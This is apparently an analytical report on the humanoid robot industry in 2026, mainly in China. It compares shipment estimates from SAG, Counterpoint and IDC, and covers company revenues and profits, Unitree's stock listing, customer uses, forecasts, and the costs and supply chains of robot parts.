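Revenue can help check these volumes, but only Unitree and UBTECH report humanoid revenue separately in stock exchange filings. AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half, according to its co-founder, Peng Zhihui (Global Times, 2026), up from 1.05 billion yuan in all of 2025.

| Company and period | Revenue counted | Humanoids | Yuan per humanoid |
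|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree, 2025 | 868 million, humanoids only | 5,215 sold | 166,000 |
| Unitree, January–September 2026 | 1,817 million, whole company | About 11,200 (Counterpoint) | 162,000 |
| AgiBot, first half of 2026 | About 2,000 million, whole company | 8,400 (SAG) to 9,700 (Counterpoint) | 206,000–238,000 |
| UBTECH full-size, first half of 2026 | 590 million, including services | 921 sold | 641,000 |
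| UBTECH small, first half of 2026 | 33 million, including services | 15,202 sold | 2,150 |

The two whole-company figures are upper limits. In 2025, robot dogs brought Unitree 698 million yuan, or 42% of its main revenue, and parts brought in another 104 million. If both businesses kept up their 2025 pace, humanoids brought in about 1.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. That is around 108,000 yuan per humanoid, a third less than in 2025. If robot dog sales grew, the average would be even lower.

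Part of the fall may come from using Counterpoint's count, which is higher than SAG's. But using SAG's first-half estimate of 5,900 instead raises the average only to about 120,000 yuan. Unitree therefore seems to be selling cheaper models, cutting prices, or both. It had warned in its prospectus that weaker demand for rented robots could lead makers to compete on price.

AgiBot also sells robot dogs, robotic hands and commercial cleaning robots, runs a rental service, and collects and prepares training data. Peng's figure combines revenue from all of these with humanoid sales, so the average AgiBot humanoid must bring in less than the table suggests. An average above Unitree's is still plausible, because AgiBot sells more full-size and wheeled machines. Even if all 2 billion yuan came from humanoids, it would be about 40% of IDC's estimate of world revenue, compared with AgiBot's 35% share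 of shipments in IDC's data, so the claimed volume and revenue are at least compatible.

UBTECH's average revenue per full-size robot has been falling too. It was about 849,000 yuan in the first half of 2025, when the company sold only 45 of them, and 760,000 yuan for the full year.

### Which companies earn a profit

Unitree is profitable and UBTECH is not. AgiBot announced its revenue but not its profit, and rising sales don't show that a company is profitable.

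Unitree made a net profit of 278 million yuan in 2025, after a charge of 349 million for shares set aside for its staff. Excluding that charge and other one-off items, it earned 591 million. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, was 60%, up from 44% in 2023.

Unitree had a profitable business in robot dogs before humanoid sales grew rapidly. It sold more than 33,000 robot dogs from 2023 to 2025, and an investor who had helped examine the company told China Securities Journal (2026) that they were its first product to make money at scale. Unitree also designs many of its own parts and earned about 44% of its 2025 revenue abroad. Above all, it spent little on research, with a total of 265 million yuan over the three years to 2025, compared with UBTECH's 303 million in the first half of 2026 alone.

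Unitree is becoming less frugal. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 68% from a year earlier, but its profit excluding one-off items fell 53%. Research costs went up, and the company paid heavily for publicity around the Spring Festival gala, China's most watched television show. For the first half of the year, the fall in profit was smaller, at 19%, according to The Standard (2026).

Unitree reported revenue of 1.817 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 56%, and a net profit of 387 million, up 271%. The profit comparison is flattering because the staff-share charge had pushed the company into a loss in the first half of 2025. Subtracting the half-year figures shows that third-quarter profit fell by about a sixth, from roughly 136 million yuan to about 113 million, while revenue grew 70%.

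UBTECH lost 339 million yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 440 million a year earlier. Its gross margin rose to 44.7%, mostly because full-size humanoids are more profitable than its other products. Humanoids of all sizes brought in less than half of its 1.27 billion yuan in revenue. The rest came from other robots, pet and household devices, and garden machinery and vehicle parts made by a company it had recently acquired.

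UBTECH spent 24% of its revenue on research, while Unitree spent 8.5% in 2025. UBTECH also has to adapt its robots to each factory job, which involves planning, testing and training. It set aside 91 million yuan for money it might not be able to collect, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. It may therefore wait a long time for the cash from some of the sales behind its growth, or never receive it.

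### Unitree's stock market listing

Unitree went public on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. The exchange accepted its application on 20 March 2026 and the listing committee approved it on 1 June. The 73 days from acceptance to approval were a record, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Trading began on 19 August.

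Unitree sought to raise 4.2 billion yuan ($620 million). Nearly half, 2.02 billion, is for AI models, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Another 1.11 billion is for robot bodies, 624 million for a factory and 445 million for new products. TrendForce reports that Unitree plans enough capacity for 75,000 humanoids a year, about 13 times what it built in 2025.

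The emphasis on AI reflects a weakness in Unitree's robots. They can run, dance and turn somersaults using software that controls movement and balance, but doing a useful job in an unfamiliar place also requires a model that can interpret the scene and choose what to do. At the time of its prospectus, Unitree had not put its own general-purpose models of that kind into its robots on a large scale. It was testing them in its factory, where robots assembled joint motors.

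Unitree sold its shares at 150.80 yuan, according to China Securities Journal (2026). They reached 1,100 yuan and have since traded as low as 450.70, according to Google's market data. Even near that low, the shares cost about 300 times the company's annual earnings per share. Investors are paying for the business to become far larger, even though its underlying profit is falling.

### Personal robots for $3,000

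Some new machines are much cheaper than the G1. On 1 October 2026, PrimeBOT began delivering its Q1 and T1 personal robots in seven Chinese cities, both priced from 19,999 yuan ($3,000). Global Times reported that the company announced its 5,000th robot on 25 October and its 10,000th two weeks later.

PrimeBOT's deliveries began too late to affect the first-half totals and probably too late to affect Counterpoint's third-quarter figures. It is unclear whether trackers will count them in the fourth quarter. SAG, Counterpoint and IDC evidently excluded UBTECH's small robots, which brought in only about 2,150 yuan each. PrimeBOT's robots cost roughly nine times as much but only a fifth of the G1's starting price, which puts them between the products these firms have excluded and those they have counted.

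If PrimeBOT ships all 10,000 robots by the end of December and a tracker counts them, it could rank ahead of AgiBot for the fourth quarter. AgiBot shipped about 4,600 humanoids in the third quarter. At their starting price, the 10,000 robots would bring in about 200 million yuan, roughly what UBTECH earns from 310 full-size robots.

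## Who buys the robots, what they do, and how fast sales may grow

Chinese customers bought more than 85% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 by SAG's estimate, and 77.9% by IDC's. Counterpoint put China's share at more than 80% for 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Most of the growth was therefore in China, but sales elsewhere grew just as fast. IDC's growth rates, 426% for China and 432% for the world, imply that China's share of purchases fell by about a point in a year. Purchases outside China rose from about 1,000 robots to about 5,500.

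### How many robots China exported

Chinese makers' and buyers' shares of shipments imply that China exported about 2,300 humanoids in the half-year on SAG's figures and about 4,300 on IDC's. Both estimates assume that Chinese customers bought no foreign humanoids, and that the shares reported as "more than" 97%, 95% and 85% are only slightly above those numbers. One percentage point equals about 190 robots in SAG's data, so if Chinese buyers took 88% instead of 85%, the export estimate would fall by a quarter.

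Chinese customs data offer an outside check. Since January 2026, "intelligent bionic robots" have had their own tariff code, which covers humanoids, robot dogs, and mechanical fish and birds. China exported more than 10,000 of these robots to more than 90 countries and regions in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *AI-related trade sees strong growth in H1 of 2026* (2026). Humanoid exports were probably well below that total, since companies worldwide ship about twice as many robot dogs as humanoids.

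Zhejiang province, where Unitree is based, exported 430 million yuan of intelligent bionic robots, about 60% of the national total, according to Zhejiang Daily's *上半年浙江智能仿生机器人出口总额约占全国六成* (2026). That implies about 720 million yuan ($106 million) for the whole country. At IDC's world average of $29,600 a robot, 4,300 humanoids would be worth $127 million, more than everything exported under the code. Either fewer than 4,300 went abroad or most were small, cheap models. The second is quite possible, since 4,300 humanoids at the G1's starting price would come to 430 million yuan, leaving 290 million for robot dogs and other robots under the code. Exporters may also declare some wheeled humanoids under other codes.

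The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance gave a much higher estimate for 2025 exports. According to CNMRA, the Alliance estimated that Chinese companies shipped about 20,000 humanoids that year and sold about 30% of them, or 6,000, abroad. North America took 30% of the exports, Europe 25%, the Middle East 20%, East Asia 18% and Southeast Asia 7%. The Alliance put the export share at 50% for AgiBot and 39% for Unitree.

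AgiBot cannot have exported half of its robots in early 2026 if SAG is right about buyers. Half of the 8,400 robots that SAG credited to AgiBot is 4,200, nearly twice the exports that SAG's figures imply for all Chinese makers. Unitree's 39% export share is more plausible, because the company earned about 44% of its 2025 revenue abroad. But 39% of Unitree's 5,900 robots is 2,300, which would leave no exports for other Chinese makers under SAG's figures. Unless Unitree's foreign share fell sharply, the total of 4,300 exports derived from IDC's figures is probably more accurate.

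### Three accounts of use

The three research firms appear to disagree about what customers want humanoids for. SAG's founder, Linda Sui, said industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, according to GDN Online (2026). Counterpoint and IDC both found that more than 60% went to shows, research and recording training data. Each robot count below is the firm's percentage multiplied by its total shipments.

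| Firm | Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | Industrial and commercial | Over 70% | Over 13,400 |
| Counterpoint | Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,600 |
| Counterpoint | Data production and research | 27% | 6,100 |
| Counterpoint | Service and guidance | 19% | 4,300 |
| Counterpoint | Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,900 |
| Counterpoint | Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |
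| IDC | Research and education, performance, government data-collection centres | 69% | 17,200 |
| IDC | Everything else | 31% | 7,700 |

Most of the gap could come from what SAG counts as "commercial." A company that buys a robot to rent out for shows is making a commercial purchase. SAG's category may include every use except data production and research. Counterpoint's shares for the other four uses add up to 70.3%, almost exactly SAG's figure.

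SAG has not published its definitions, so the match may be a coincidence. TechRepublic also reports that SAG contrasted AgiBot's industrial and commercial customers with Unitree's research, education and performance customers, as if performance were a separate category, which counts against the match. SAG may instead have counted company-run data-collection centres as industrial. Adding data production and research to Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics shares gives about 64%, which is also fairly close.

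The makers' product ranges show that the 70% cannot consist mainly of factory robots. If AgiBot's product mix was the same as in 2025, it shipped about 4,400 wheeled and full-size robots. Adding UBTECH's full-size robots and Galbot's wheeled ones brings the count to about 6,300, a third of SAG's total, and many of these went to pharmacies, parks and data-collection centres. Smaller makers would add some, but far too few to reach 13,400. Counterpoint's estimate of about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses fits these figures much better.

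All three firms agree on the direction of change. The share of shipments going to IDC's three leading uses fell from 83.8% in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026, according to ITHome. Shipments for other uses grew from about 2,900 robots in all of 2025 to 7,700 in those six months. Counterpoint's equivalent figure, which covers everything outside entertainment, data and research, is about 8,900 robots.

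Factories account for a larger share of humanoid robot revenue than of units. Manufacturing brought in 17% of the world's humanoid revenue in 2025, compared with 26% for entertainment and 22% for data production, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026). Manufacturing's share of units was lower, rising to 13% only in early 2026, so factory customers were evidently paying more per robot than the average buyer.

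### Recording data

At data-collection centres, people guide robots through tasks to record training data. IDC still counts government-built centres among the main destinations for new robots. Unitree sells the G1-D, a two-armed robot on wheels, for collecting this data. AgiBot runs its own data factory and sells the recordings as a service.

The amount of data recorded looks small for the number of robots. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) put China's accumulated training data at tens of thousands of hours, or nearly a petabyte. A hundred robots recording for five hours a day would produce 10,000 hours in 20 working days. Thousands of robots should have produced far more than IDC's figure, even if some are not yet in use. IDC may have counted only the datasets that companies share, or the robots may be idle for much of the day. If they are idle, more shipments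 to such centres will not bring a proportional increase in data.

Universities are the other large customer in this group. Jiang Han, an analyst at the consultancy Pangoal, said many of the robots in large announced deliveries go to universities and institutes for work on algorithms (World Internet Conference, 2026). IDC sees this market spreading from universities to vocational colleges, and to primary and secondary schools that teach AI.

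Both kinds of customer buy robots as equipment for research and teaching, and how many they need depends on budgets and the number of laboratories. A data-collection centre that has no room for more robots won't need any until it expands or the old ones wear out.

### Shows, hire and theme parks

Entertainment is the largest use in Counterpoint's data. Many of these robots belong to rental companies, which send them to events with staff to set up and look after them. Renting suits customers who need a robot for a day and would struggle to maintain one. IDC found that users' acceptance of leasing and subscription had doubled in a year.

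Hire companies buy robots ahead of bookings, so shipments can keep rising for a while after demand for shows has levelled off. Falling hire prices would be an early sign that the companies had more robots than they could hire out.

The largest deployment is at a Chimelong theme park in Hengqin, next to Macau. From 24 September, more than 300 AgiBot robots worked there for eight hours a day at over a hundred spots, according to Ziniu News' *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%* (2026). The small X2 entertains visitors in queues, the full-size A3 plays table tennis with them, and the wheeled G2 handles objects. Counterpoint expects AgiBot to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's parks by the end of the year. That would equal more than a fifth of AgiBot's third-quarter shipments.

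Working eight hours a day in a crowd tests a robot's batteries, joints and software. But Ziniu News, whose article reads like promotion for AgiBot, does not report whether the robots broke down, what the staffing levels were or how ticket sales were affected. A park can also profit from robots that attract visitors without replacing any employees, so success there would not show that the same machines could do a warehouse job.

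### Pharmacies, shops and homes

Galbot's robots do more precise work, fetching medicines from pharmacy shelves. By the third quarter, the project with Meituan had gone from trials to daily operation. Counterpoint considers retail one of the hardest places to start, because the stock changes constantly and the shop never closes. Weaknesses that laboratory tests miss soon show up there. Galbot uses the transactions to improve its software, and Counterpoint describes such shops as important sources of training data. Galbot therefore has a reason to open more, even if they lose money at first.

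AgiBot has also placed 100 robots in shops run by the cookware maker ASD, where X2s greet customers, explain products and lead them to shelves for more than ten hours a day. This work is more like the theme park job than the pharmacy job, since the robots mostly talk and walk. There are no published figures for either Galbot's or AgiBot's deployment on sales per shop or on orders that needed human help.

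Robots have made the least progress in homes. A Beijing cleaning service sends a robot that can arrange shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags, but a human cleaner comes with it, so the service does not yet save any labour. Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, reported that one customer found the robot impressive to watch, but not very efficient and too big for a small home.

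### Factory trials

AgiBot has published the most detailed factory result. From 23 to 28 June, it ran eight robots around the clock on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang, according to Shanghai Municipal Government. The robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts to within a millimetre, and sorted good products from faulty ones without a mistake. AgiBot's account does not include how many tablets the robots handled per hour, how often staff stepped in, or how long a person would take to do the same job. The run also totalled at most 1,152 robot-hours, about as many hours as one full-time employee works in seven months.

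AgiBot's figures for installation time may be more important. The first workstation took about four months to go live, and later copies took one to two weeks each. Engineering time is a large part of the cost of any factory robot, so if these figures hold at other customers' plants, a company that has paid for one station could add more quite cheaply. But copying a station within one factory is much easier than setting up a different task elsewhere.

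UBTECH's target of 5,000 Walker S robots for 2026 is a test of demand from carmakers and electronics companies. The company still had at least 4,000 to sell after the first half, and its third-quarter growth came largely from the U1 rather than the Walker S. To meet the target, UBTECH probably has to ship most of the year's factory robots between October and December.

Counterpoint has become more cautious about industrial use. In February it said that 2026 would be the first year of large-scale industrial deployment. In August it expected service and industrial pilots to turn into mass deployments during the second half of the year. By December this had happened in services, but factories and warehouses were still mostly running experimental projects, according to Vedomosti. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, now expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

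On 29 October AgiBot presented "Worken", a proposed measure of useful work that multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by an output ratio, according to UDN's *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占* (2026). If the ratio compares a robot's output with a person's, 300 robots working unaided for eight hours at a tenth of human output would score 240 hours, equivalent to 30 people working eight hours each. This figure would be far more informative than a shipment total, provided that someone other than the maker checked the hours and the ratio.

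### Is the demand real?

The Chinese government publicly warned of a bubble in the industry in 2025, Chan reported, because commercial use lagged so far behind. State-owned companies were important early customers. Morgan Stanley counted more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) of Chinese orders that year and found that many came from state-owned companies, which wanted robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment. The total equals two-thirds of IDC's estimate of world humanoid revenue in 2025, although orders are not the same as revenue.

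Regulators acted on similar doubts in September 2026, after Unitree's shares soared on their first day and then slumped. They informally told banks that humanoid companies must show recurring revenue, and either shrinking losses or real innovation, to list, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026). NDTV's *China Slows Humanoid Robot IPO Rush As Hype Outruns Reality*, a syndicated Reuters story, quoted one source who called such listings effectively frozen and another who described only a slowdown. AgiBot began the process of listing in Hong Kong in July and reportedly paused it in October.

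The regulators were mainly concerned about revenue from data-collection centres and joint ventures that local governments largely pay for. These orders can help a company reach the sales it needs for a listing without showing that independent customers want its robots. One anonymous person close to investors told Reuters that some companies' valuations could fall by 60 to 70% without the revenue linked to these centres. Shao Tianlan, who runs the robotics company Mech-Mind, publicly made a similar accusation and added that some companies were booking sales to related parties. Mech-Mind competes with humanoid companies for investors, so it could benefit from doubts about them.

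Data-collection centres alone cannot explain the surge in shipments. Subtracting all of the 27% that Counterpoint assigns to data production and research from its first-half total leaves about 16,400 robots, still nearly three times the whole market a year earlier. The doubts apply more strongly to individual companies that rely on orders from these centres, and to revenue, because robots that record data tend to cost more than small dancing robots.

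Spare capacity is another reason for caution. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up whose main model costs about $99,000, had around 1,000 orders by June and had built only a few hundred robots. It said it could deliver 5,000 in the year if it received enough orders. Chibo Tang of the investment firm Gobi Partners argued that uses were still too limited to support real mass production. Zhan Kun, AgiBot's supply-chain chief, also named the shortage of commercially viable uses as the main constraint, ahead of manufacturing capacity. Many factories already own robotic arms that repeat a single task reliably, so they may need few humanoids.

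Repeat purchases would be the best evidence of satisfied customers, but companies rarely report them. Booster receives repeat orders, but mostly from developers and schools rather than employers looking for labour. Chimelong's planned growth from 300 robots to about 1,000 would be a stronger sign if the park is paying full price. Free trials are not evidence of demand. A programme launched at the World Robot Conference will select 1,000 uses a year for free robot trials, according to the Beijing Municipal Government.

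The makers reply that customers are already moving beyond demonstrations, and the falling share of IDC's three leading uses supports this. Matrix says its buyers include coffee chains and hotels. AgiBot argues that robots help employers who cannot find or keep staff, and that robots do not miss shifts. Makers also expect costs to fall as volumes rise, which would make more jobs worth automating. In the short run this argument is circular, because volumes must first rise at today's prices.

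Unitree's latest results are also only weak evidence that demand is low. Its third-quarter profit was about half what analysts had forecast, but revenue was still growing fast and research spending had more than tripled to 127 million yuan, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. It is unclear whether customers will want as many robots once they have a fleet.

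### Forecasts for 2026

Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 humanoids for 2026 looks likely to be met. Its count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, so another 12,000 in the fourth quarter would be enough, about 25% fewer than in the third. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

SAG's forecast of nearly 60,000 robots in 2026 is harder to reach by its own count than by Counterpoint's. By Counterpoint's count, it would take 22,000 robots in the fourth quarter, 38% more than in the third. SAG counts fewer robots and had only 19,100 at mid-year, so it needs about 41,000 in the second half. If SAG's third-quarter figure is lower than Counterpoint's by the same proportion as its first-half figure, it will be about 13,600, and the fourth-quarter figure would have to be about twice that. PrimeBOT's $3,000 robots could supply part of the increase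 if SAG decides to count them.

AgiBot expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots in 2026, according to an article from the Shanghai Municipal Government. Counterpoint estimates that it shipped about 14,300 in the first nine months. To reach even 40,000, AgiBot would have to ship more than five times as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third. It built its 20,000th robot only in September. The range is so close to forecasts for the whole industry that the article may have mistakenly attributed an industry forecast to AgiBot.

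### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasts were too low. Morgan Stanley predicted in January that China's shipments would reach 14,000 in 2026, then doubled that to 28,000, and in June raised it again to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. Even by SAG's low count, Chinese customers bought more than 14,000 in the first six months. Sales in China passed the second forecast by the end of September if Chinese customers bought about 80% of Counterpoint's 38,000. Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers, leaving out prototypes, trial machines and robots for a maker's own use, which makes the miss larger.

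In December 2025 TrendForce forecast shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, a rise of over 700%, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The total may well prove right, but the growth rate looks too high because it implies only about 6,000 shipments in 2025, well under half of what other firms later estimated. In April TrendForce expected Chinese output to grow by up to 94%, and in July its *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026) put the growth in China's shipments at 107%. Counterpoint's nine-month world total was already about 138% above its figure for the whole of 2025.

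A Chinese robot industry blue book published by OFweek (2026) forecast that China's output would pass 100,000 robots in 2026, which looks too high. By Counterpoint's count, reaching that total would take more than 60,000 robots in the last quarter. It would be within reach only under a very broad definition of humanoid robots, such as one that includes UBTECH's educational robots.

Analysts have overestimated how soon humanoids would do industrial work, even as they underestimated how many robots companies could sell. In January, Counterpoint Research predicted that the number of humanoids installed worldwide would pass 100,000 by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and carmaking taking 72% of that year's installations. The 100,000 figure now looks modest because, after 16,000 in 2025 and perhaps 54,000 in 2026, the total would pass it even if shipments fell by almost half in 2027. The 72%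 share looks far off, since factories and warehouses took less than 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026.

### Forecasts for 2030

Between April and September 2026, IDC raised its forecast for 2030 by about half, from more than 510,000 humanoids to more than 750,000. The table shows the yearly growth each long-range forecast requires.

| Forecaster | Starting point | 2030 | Growth needed per year |
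|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 60,000 in 2026 | 500,000 | 70% |
| IDC, April | 18,000 in 2025 | 510,000 | 95% |
| IDC, September | 18,000 in 2025 | 750,000 | 111% |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 50,000 in 2026 | 446,000 | 73% |

SAG's forecast looks more cautious than it is because its growth rate starts from a different year than IDC's. Measured from SAG's April estimate of 16,400 robots in 2025, the forecast implies growth of 98% a year, about the same as IDC's earlier forecast. If IDC counts around 60,000 robots for 2026, its new forecast implies growth of 88% a year after that. Growth in 2026 will be well above all of these rates, but a market of 16,000 robots is far easier to triple than one of several hundred thousand.

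Present uses could not absorb the 500,000 robots SAG forecasts for 2030. By Counterpoint's figures, entertainment, data production and research together take about 27,000 robots a year. If those customers bought five times as many in 2030, they would account for about 136,000. The other 364,000, about six times SAG's forecast for the whole world market in 2026, would have to go mainly to factories, warehouses, shops and other services. Sales on that scale depend on robots doing paid work well enough for ordinary employers to buy them. Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake the present ones within five years. IDC found that more than 80% of users plan to put robots to work within three years on tasks such as stacking, carrying and loading machines, though reporting such a plan does not commit them to it.

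Different assumptions about household demand may explain part of the gap between SAG's and IDC's forecasts. SAG does not expect general-purpose home robots to reach a mass market within five years, while IDC based its higher forecast partly on small humanoids for consumers. A parent who buys a talking robot for a child needs much less from it than a factory manager does, so the extra 250,000 robots in IDC's forecast could be sold even if humanoids don't work much better than they do now.

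## Parts, costs and the supply chain

For humanoids to become much cheaper, the largest savings will have to come from the joints. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, published in April 2026, estimates that the joints' actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. A full set of parts typically costs between $30,000 and $150,000, and the industry's long-term target is under $20,000. The parts for Unitree's small G1 already appear to cost well below that.

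### Inside a humanoid robot

The table shows McKinsey's cost shares. Hands have no share of their own because their motors and sensors usually count under actuators and sensors.

| Part | What it does | Typical number | Share of parts cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Move the joints | 20–40 in the body | 40–60% |
| Sensors | Track surroundings, balance and contact | Several kinds | 10–20% |
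| Computer and controllers | Run the AI model and coordinate the joints | One main module, plus joint controllers | 10–15% |
| Frame | Holds the parts and carries the load | One | 5–10% |
| Battery | Supplies power | One pack | 5–10% |
| Wiring, cooling and the rest | – | – | 10–15% |

An actuator has four main parts. An electric motor spins quickly but with little turning force, so a set of gears, called the reducer, slows the rotation and multiplies the force. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and a small circuit board, called the driver, controls the motor's current. The computer sets a target angle for each joint, and the driver adjusts the current until the encoder's reading matches the target, often checking more than a thousand times a second. Some joints instead use a linear actuator, in which a screw converts the motor's rotation into a straight push.

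The choice of reducer greatly affects cost. Many makers use strain-wave reducers, also called harmonic reducers, in which a thin toothed metal cup flexes as it turns. These can multiply force a hundredfold in a small space, but making one takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment and very precise cutting, according to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026). Unitree uses planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one. These rarely multiply force more than twentyfold, but ordinary machine tools can cut the gears, and actuators built with them cost up to 80% less.

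The drawback is that the motor has to work harder. The turning force, or torque, at a joint follows a simple formula:

joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

Suppose a joint needs 60 newton-metres of torque. With a 100:1 strain-wave reducer that is 87% efficient, the motor must supply about 0.7 newton-metres. With a 15:1 planetary reducer that is 96% efficient, it must supply about 4.2, or six times as much. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. The same motor would therefore give off about 36 times as much heat with the planetary reducer, so a planetary design needs a bigger motor with more copper.

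Early G1s overheated for this reason. They could carry 2 to 3 kg with bent arms for only two or three minutes, and then needed about half an hour to cool down. Unitree has since improved the motors and added cooling around the pelvis, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that newer G1s can carry 5 kg for 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers had no access to durability tests, so it is unclear how long the joints last.

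Optimus, the humanoid that Tesla is developing, has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its third-generation hands. *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) cites an estimate of $55,000 for the parts of the previous version of the robot, including about $21,000 for the legs and related hardware and $9,500 for the hands.

Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, map the robot's surroundings, while an inertial sensor tracks its tilt. Force and touch sensors measure contact. Cameras are cheap because carmakers and phone makers buy them in huge numbers. Force sensors that measure pushes and twists in every direction have no such mass market, and each needs careful calibration.

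### What the parts cost

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the parts of a Unitree G1 cost $8,976, based on its design and conversations with component manufacturers. Unitree's accounts suggest this is about right. *宇树科技 IPO路演* (郑, 2026) reports that the company's humanoids had a gross margin of 63.18% in 2025. At an average price of about 166,000 yuan, that implies a production cost of about 61,000 yuan, or $9,000, per robot. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the company's average includes labour and larger models.

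Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for one humanoid in 2025 cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. This is the best-known estimate of what Chinese parts save, and is quoted here from *Humanoid Buy #2*, by the investment newsletter Trader Joe (2026).

| Robot | Parts cost | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | $8,976 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Humanoid with Chinese parts | About $46,000 | Morgan Stanley, via Trader Joe |
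| Humanoid without Chinese parts | Nearly $130,000 | Morgan Stanley, via Trader Joe |
| Tesla Optimus, second generation | About $55,000 | An analysis cited by Miller |
| Typical range | $30,000–150,000 | McKinsey |

The G1 is much smaller than Optimus and, as critics point out, lacks hands, so comparing the two is not fair. Morgan Stanley's two cost estimates are the only like-for-like comparison, and they imply that avoiding Chinese suppliers multiplies the cost by 2.8.

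Morgan Stanley's ratio of $130,000 to $46,000 is higher than ordinary price differences would produce. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that Chinese components generally cost 20 to 40% less than Western equivalents, and even a 40% discount would only reduce $130,000 to $78,000. The gap is larger for some joint parts. Strain-wave reducers from China's Leaderdrive sometimes cost a third as much as those from Japan's Harmonic Drive, and Unitree's own motors can cost as little as 30 to 40% as much as Western ones. Morgan Stanley's ratio is plausible if expensive joints make up most of the robot's cost, but it looks like an upper estimate for a maker that can choose among suppliers.

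### Why Chinese parts are cheaper

Humanoids share many parts with products Chinese factories already make in enormous numbers. China assembled 31.3 million vehicles in 2024, about 41% of them electric or plug-in hybrid. Electric cars need motors, power electronics, bearings, batteries and magnets, and their suppliers have already paid for the tools and learned to control quality. A robot maker can often adapt an existing part by changing its size or shape.

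Appliance and phone suppliers are also moving into robot parts. Jiangsu Leili once earned nearly 90% of its revenue from motors for home appliances. It moved into medical devices and cars, and now makes the tiny motors used in robot hands, according to Global Times (2026). One type of hand needs 15 or 16 of them. Leili's robot parts brought in 17.8 million yuan ($2.6 million) in the first half of 2026, only 0.77% of its sales. A supplier that depended on humanoids alone could hardly survive on that, but Leili can wait for orders because its other products cover the cost of its factories.

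Lidar makers get their volume from robots other than humanoids. RoboSense shipped 185,500 lidar units for robots in the first quarter of 2026, nearly ten times the number of humanoids that SAG counted worldwide in six months. Lawn-mowing robots were a major source of demand, and RoboSense expected to supply more than 600,000 units for them during the year. Humanoid makers can benefit from the lower prices that such orders bring.

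Having suppliers nearby saves time as well as money. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Chinese makers often have suppliers a few hours away by train and can receive samples the same day or the next. Unitree can turn a new joint design into a sample within weeks. A Western company may wait more than three months for a custom motor and gearbox because the work passes through many suppliers. Faster samples let engineers find and fix more faults in a year, which matters greatly while designs are still changing.

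Unitree makes more of its own parts than most rivals. It develops its own motors, reducers, lidar and depth cameras, so it keeps the profit an outside supplier would make on them. It buys the less critical parts from other factories. AgiBot and UBTECH depend more on outside manufacturers, though both are bringing more of the work in-house.

Unitree keeps its costs low without highly automated factories. According to its prospectus, workers assemble its robots and joints mostly by hand. At the end of 2025, its production machinery had a book value of just 11.2 million yuan ($1.7 million). It spent 68 million yuan that year on outsourced labour, about a tenth of its cost of sales. Assembling by hand lets Unitree change a design without replacing expensive equipment, but quality depends heavily on workers whom another company employs and trains. The planned factory will show whether Unitree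 can also save money through automation.

State support may lower some suppliers' prices as well, but the published cost estimates don't separate its effect from that of scale.

### Does China supply over 90% of the key parts?

The 90% claim comes from an unnamed executive of a Shenzhen robot company, who was talking about that company's own humanoids. Global Times reported it in August, citing the state broadcaster CCTV. The same article cited an unidentified analysis that also put Unitree's figure at 90%. The newsletter *Unitree Going Public* gives 85% for Unitree's complete machines.

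According to Unitree's prospectus, imports made up about 20% of the company's spending on materials from 2023 to 2025. That figure covers robot dogs as well as humanoids.

These percentages can all be correct if they measure different things. A robot contains many cheap brackets and screws but only one main computer, so the domestic share is higher by number of parts than by value. Unitree also adds value by making joints itself. If materials account for three-quarters of a robot's cost, and imports for 20% of the cost of materials, then imports are 15% of the total cost, which would match the 85% figure. But a part from a Chinese supplier may contain foreign chips or bearings, and none of these figures seems to be adjusted for that.

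Computing modules are the most important exception. Most humanoid makers use Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers that process camera images and run AI models on the robot. Unitree, AgiBot, UBTECH and Galbot were among the first companies to receive the latest version, Jetson Thor, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026). US export controls have focused on data-centre chips, but MERICS warns that they could extend to these modules as the modules become more powerful. To replace them, companies would also have to adapt the software they have built around Nvidia's tools.

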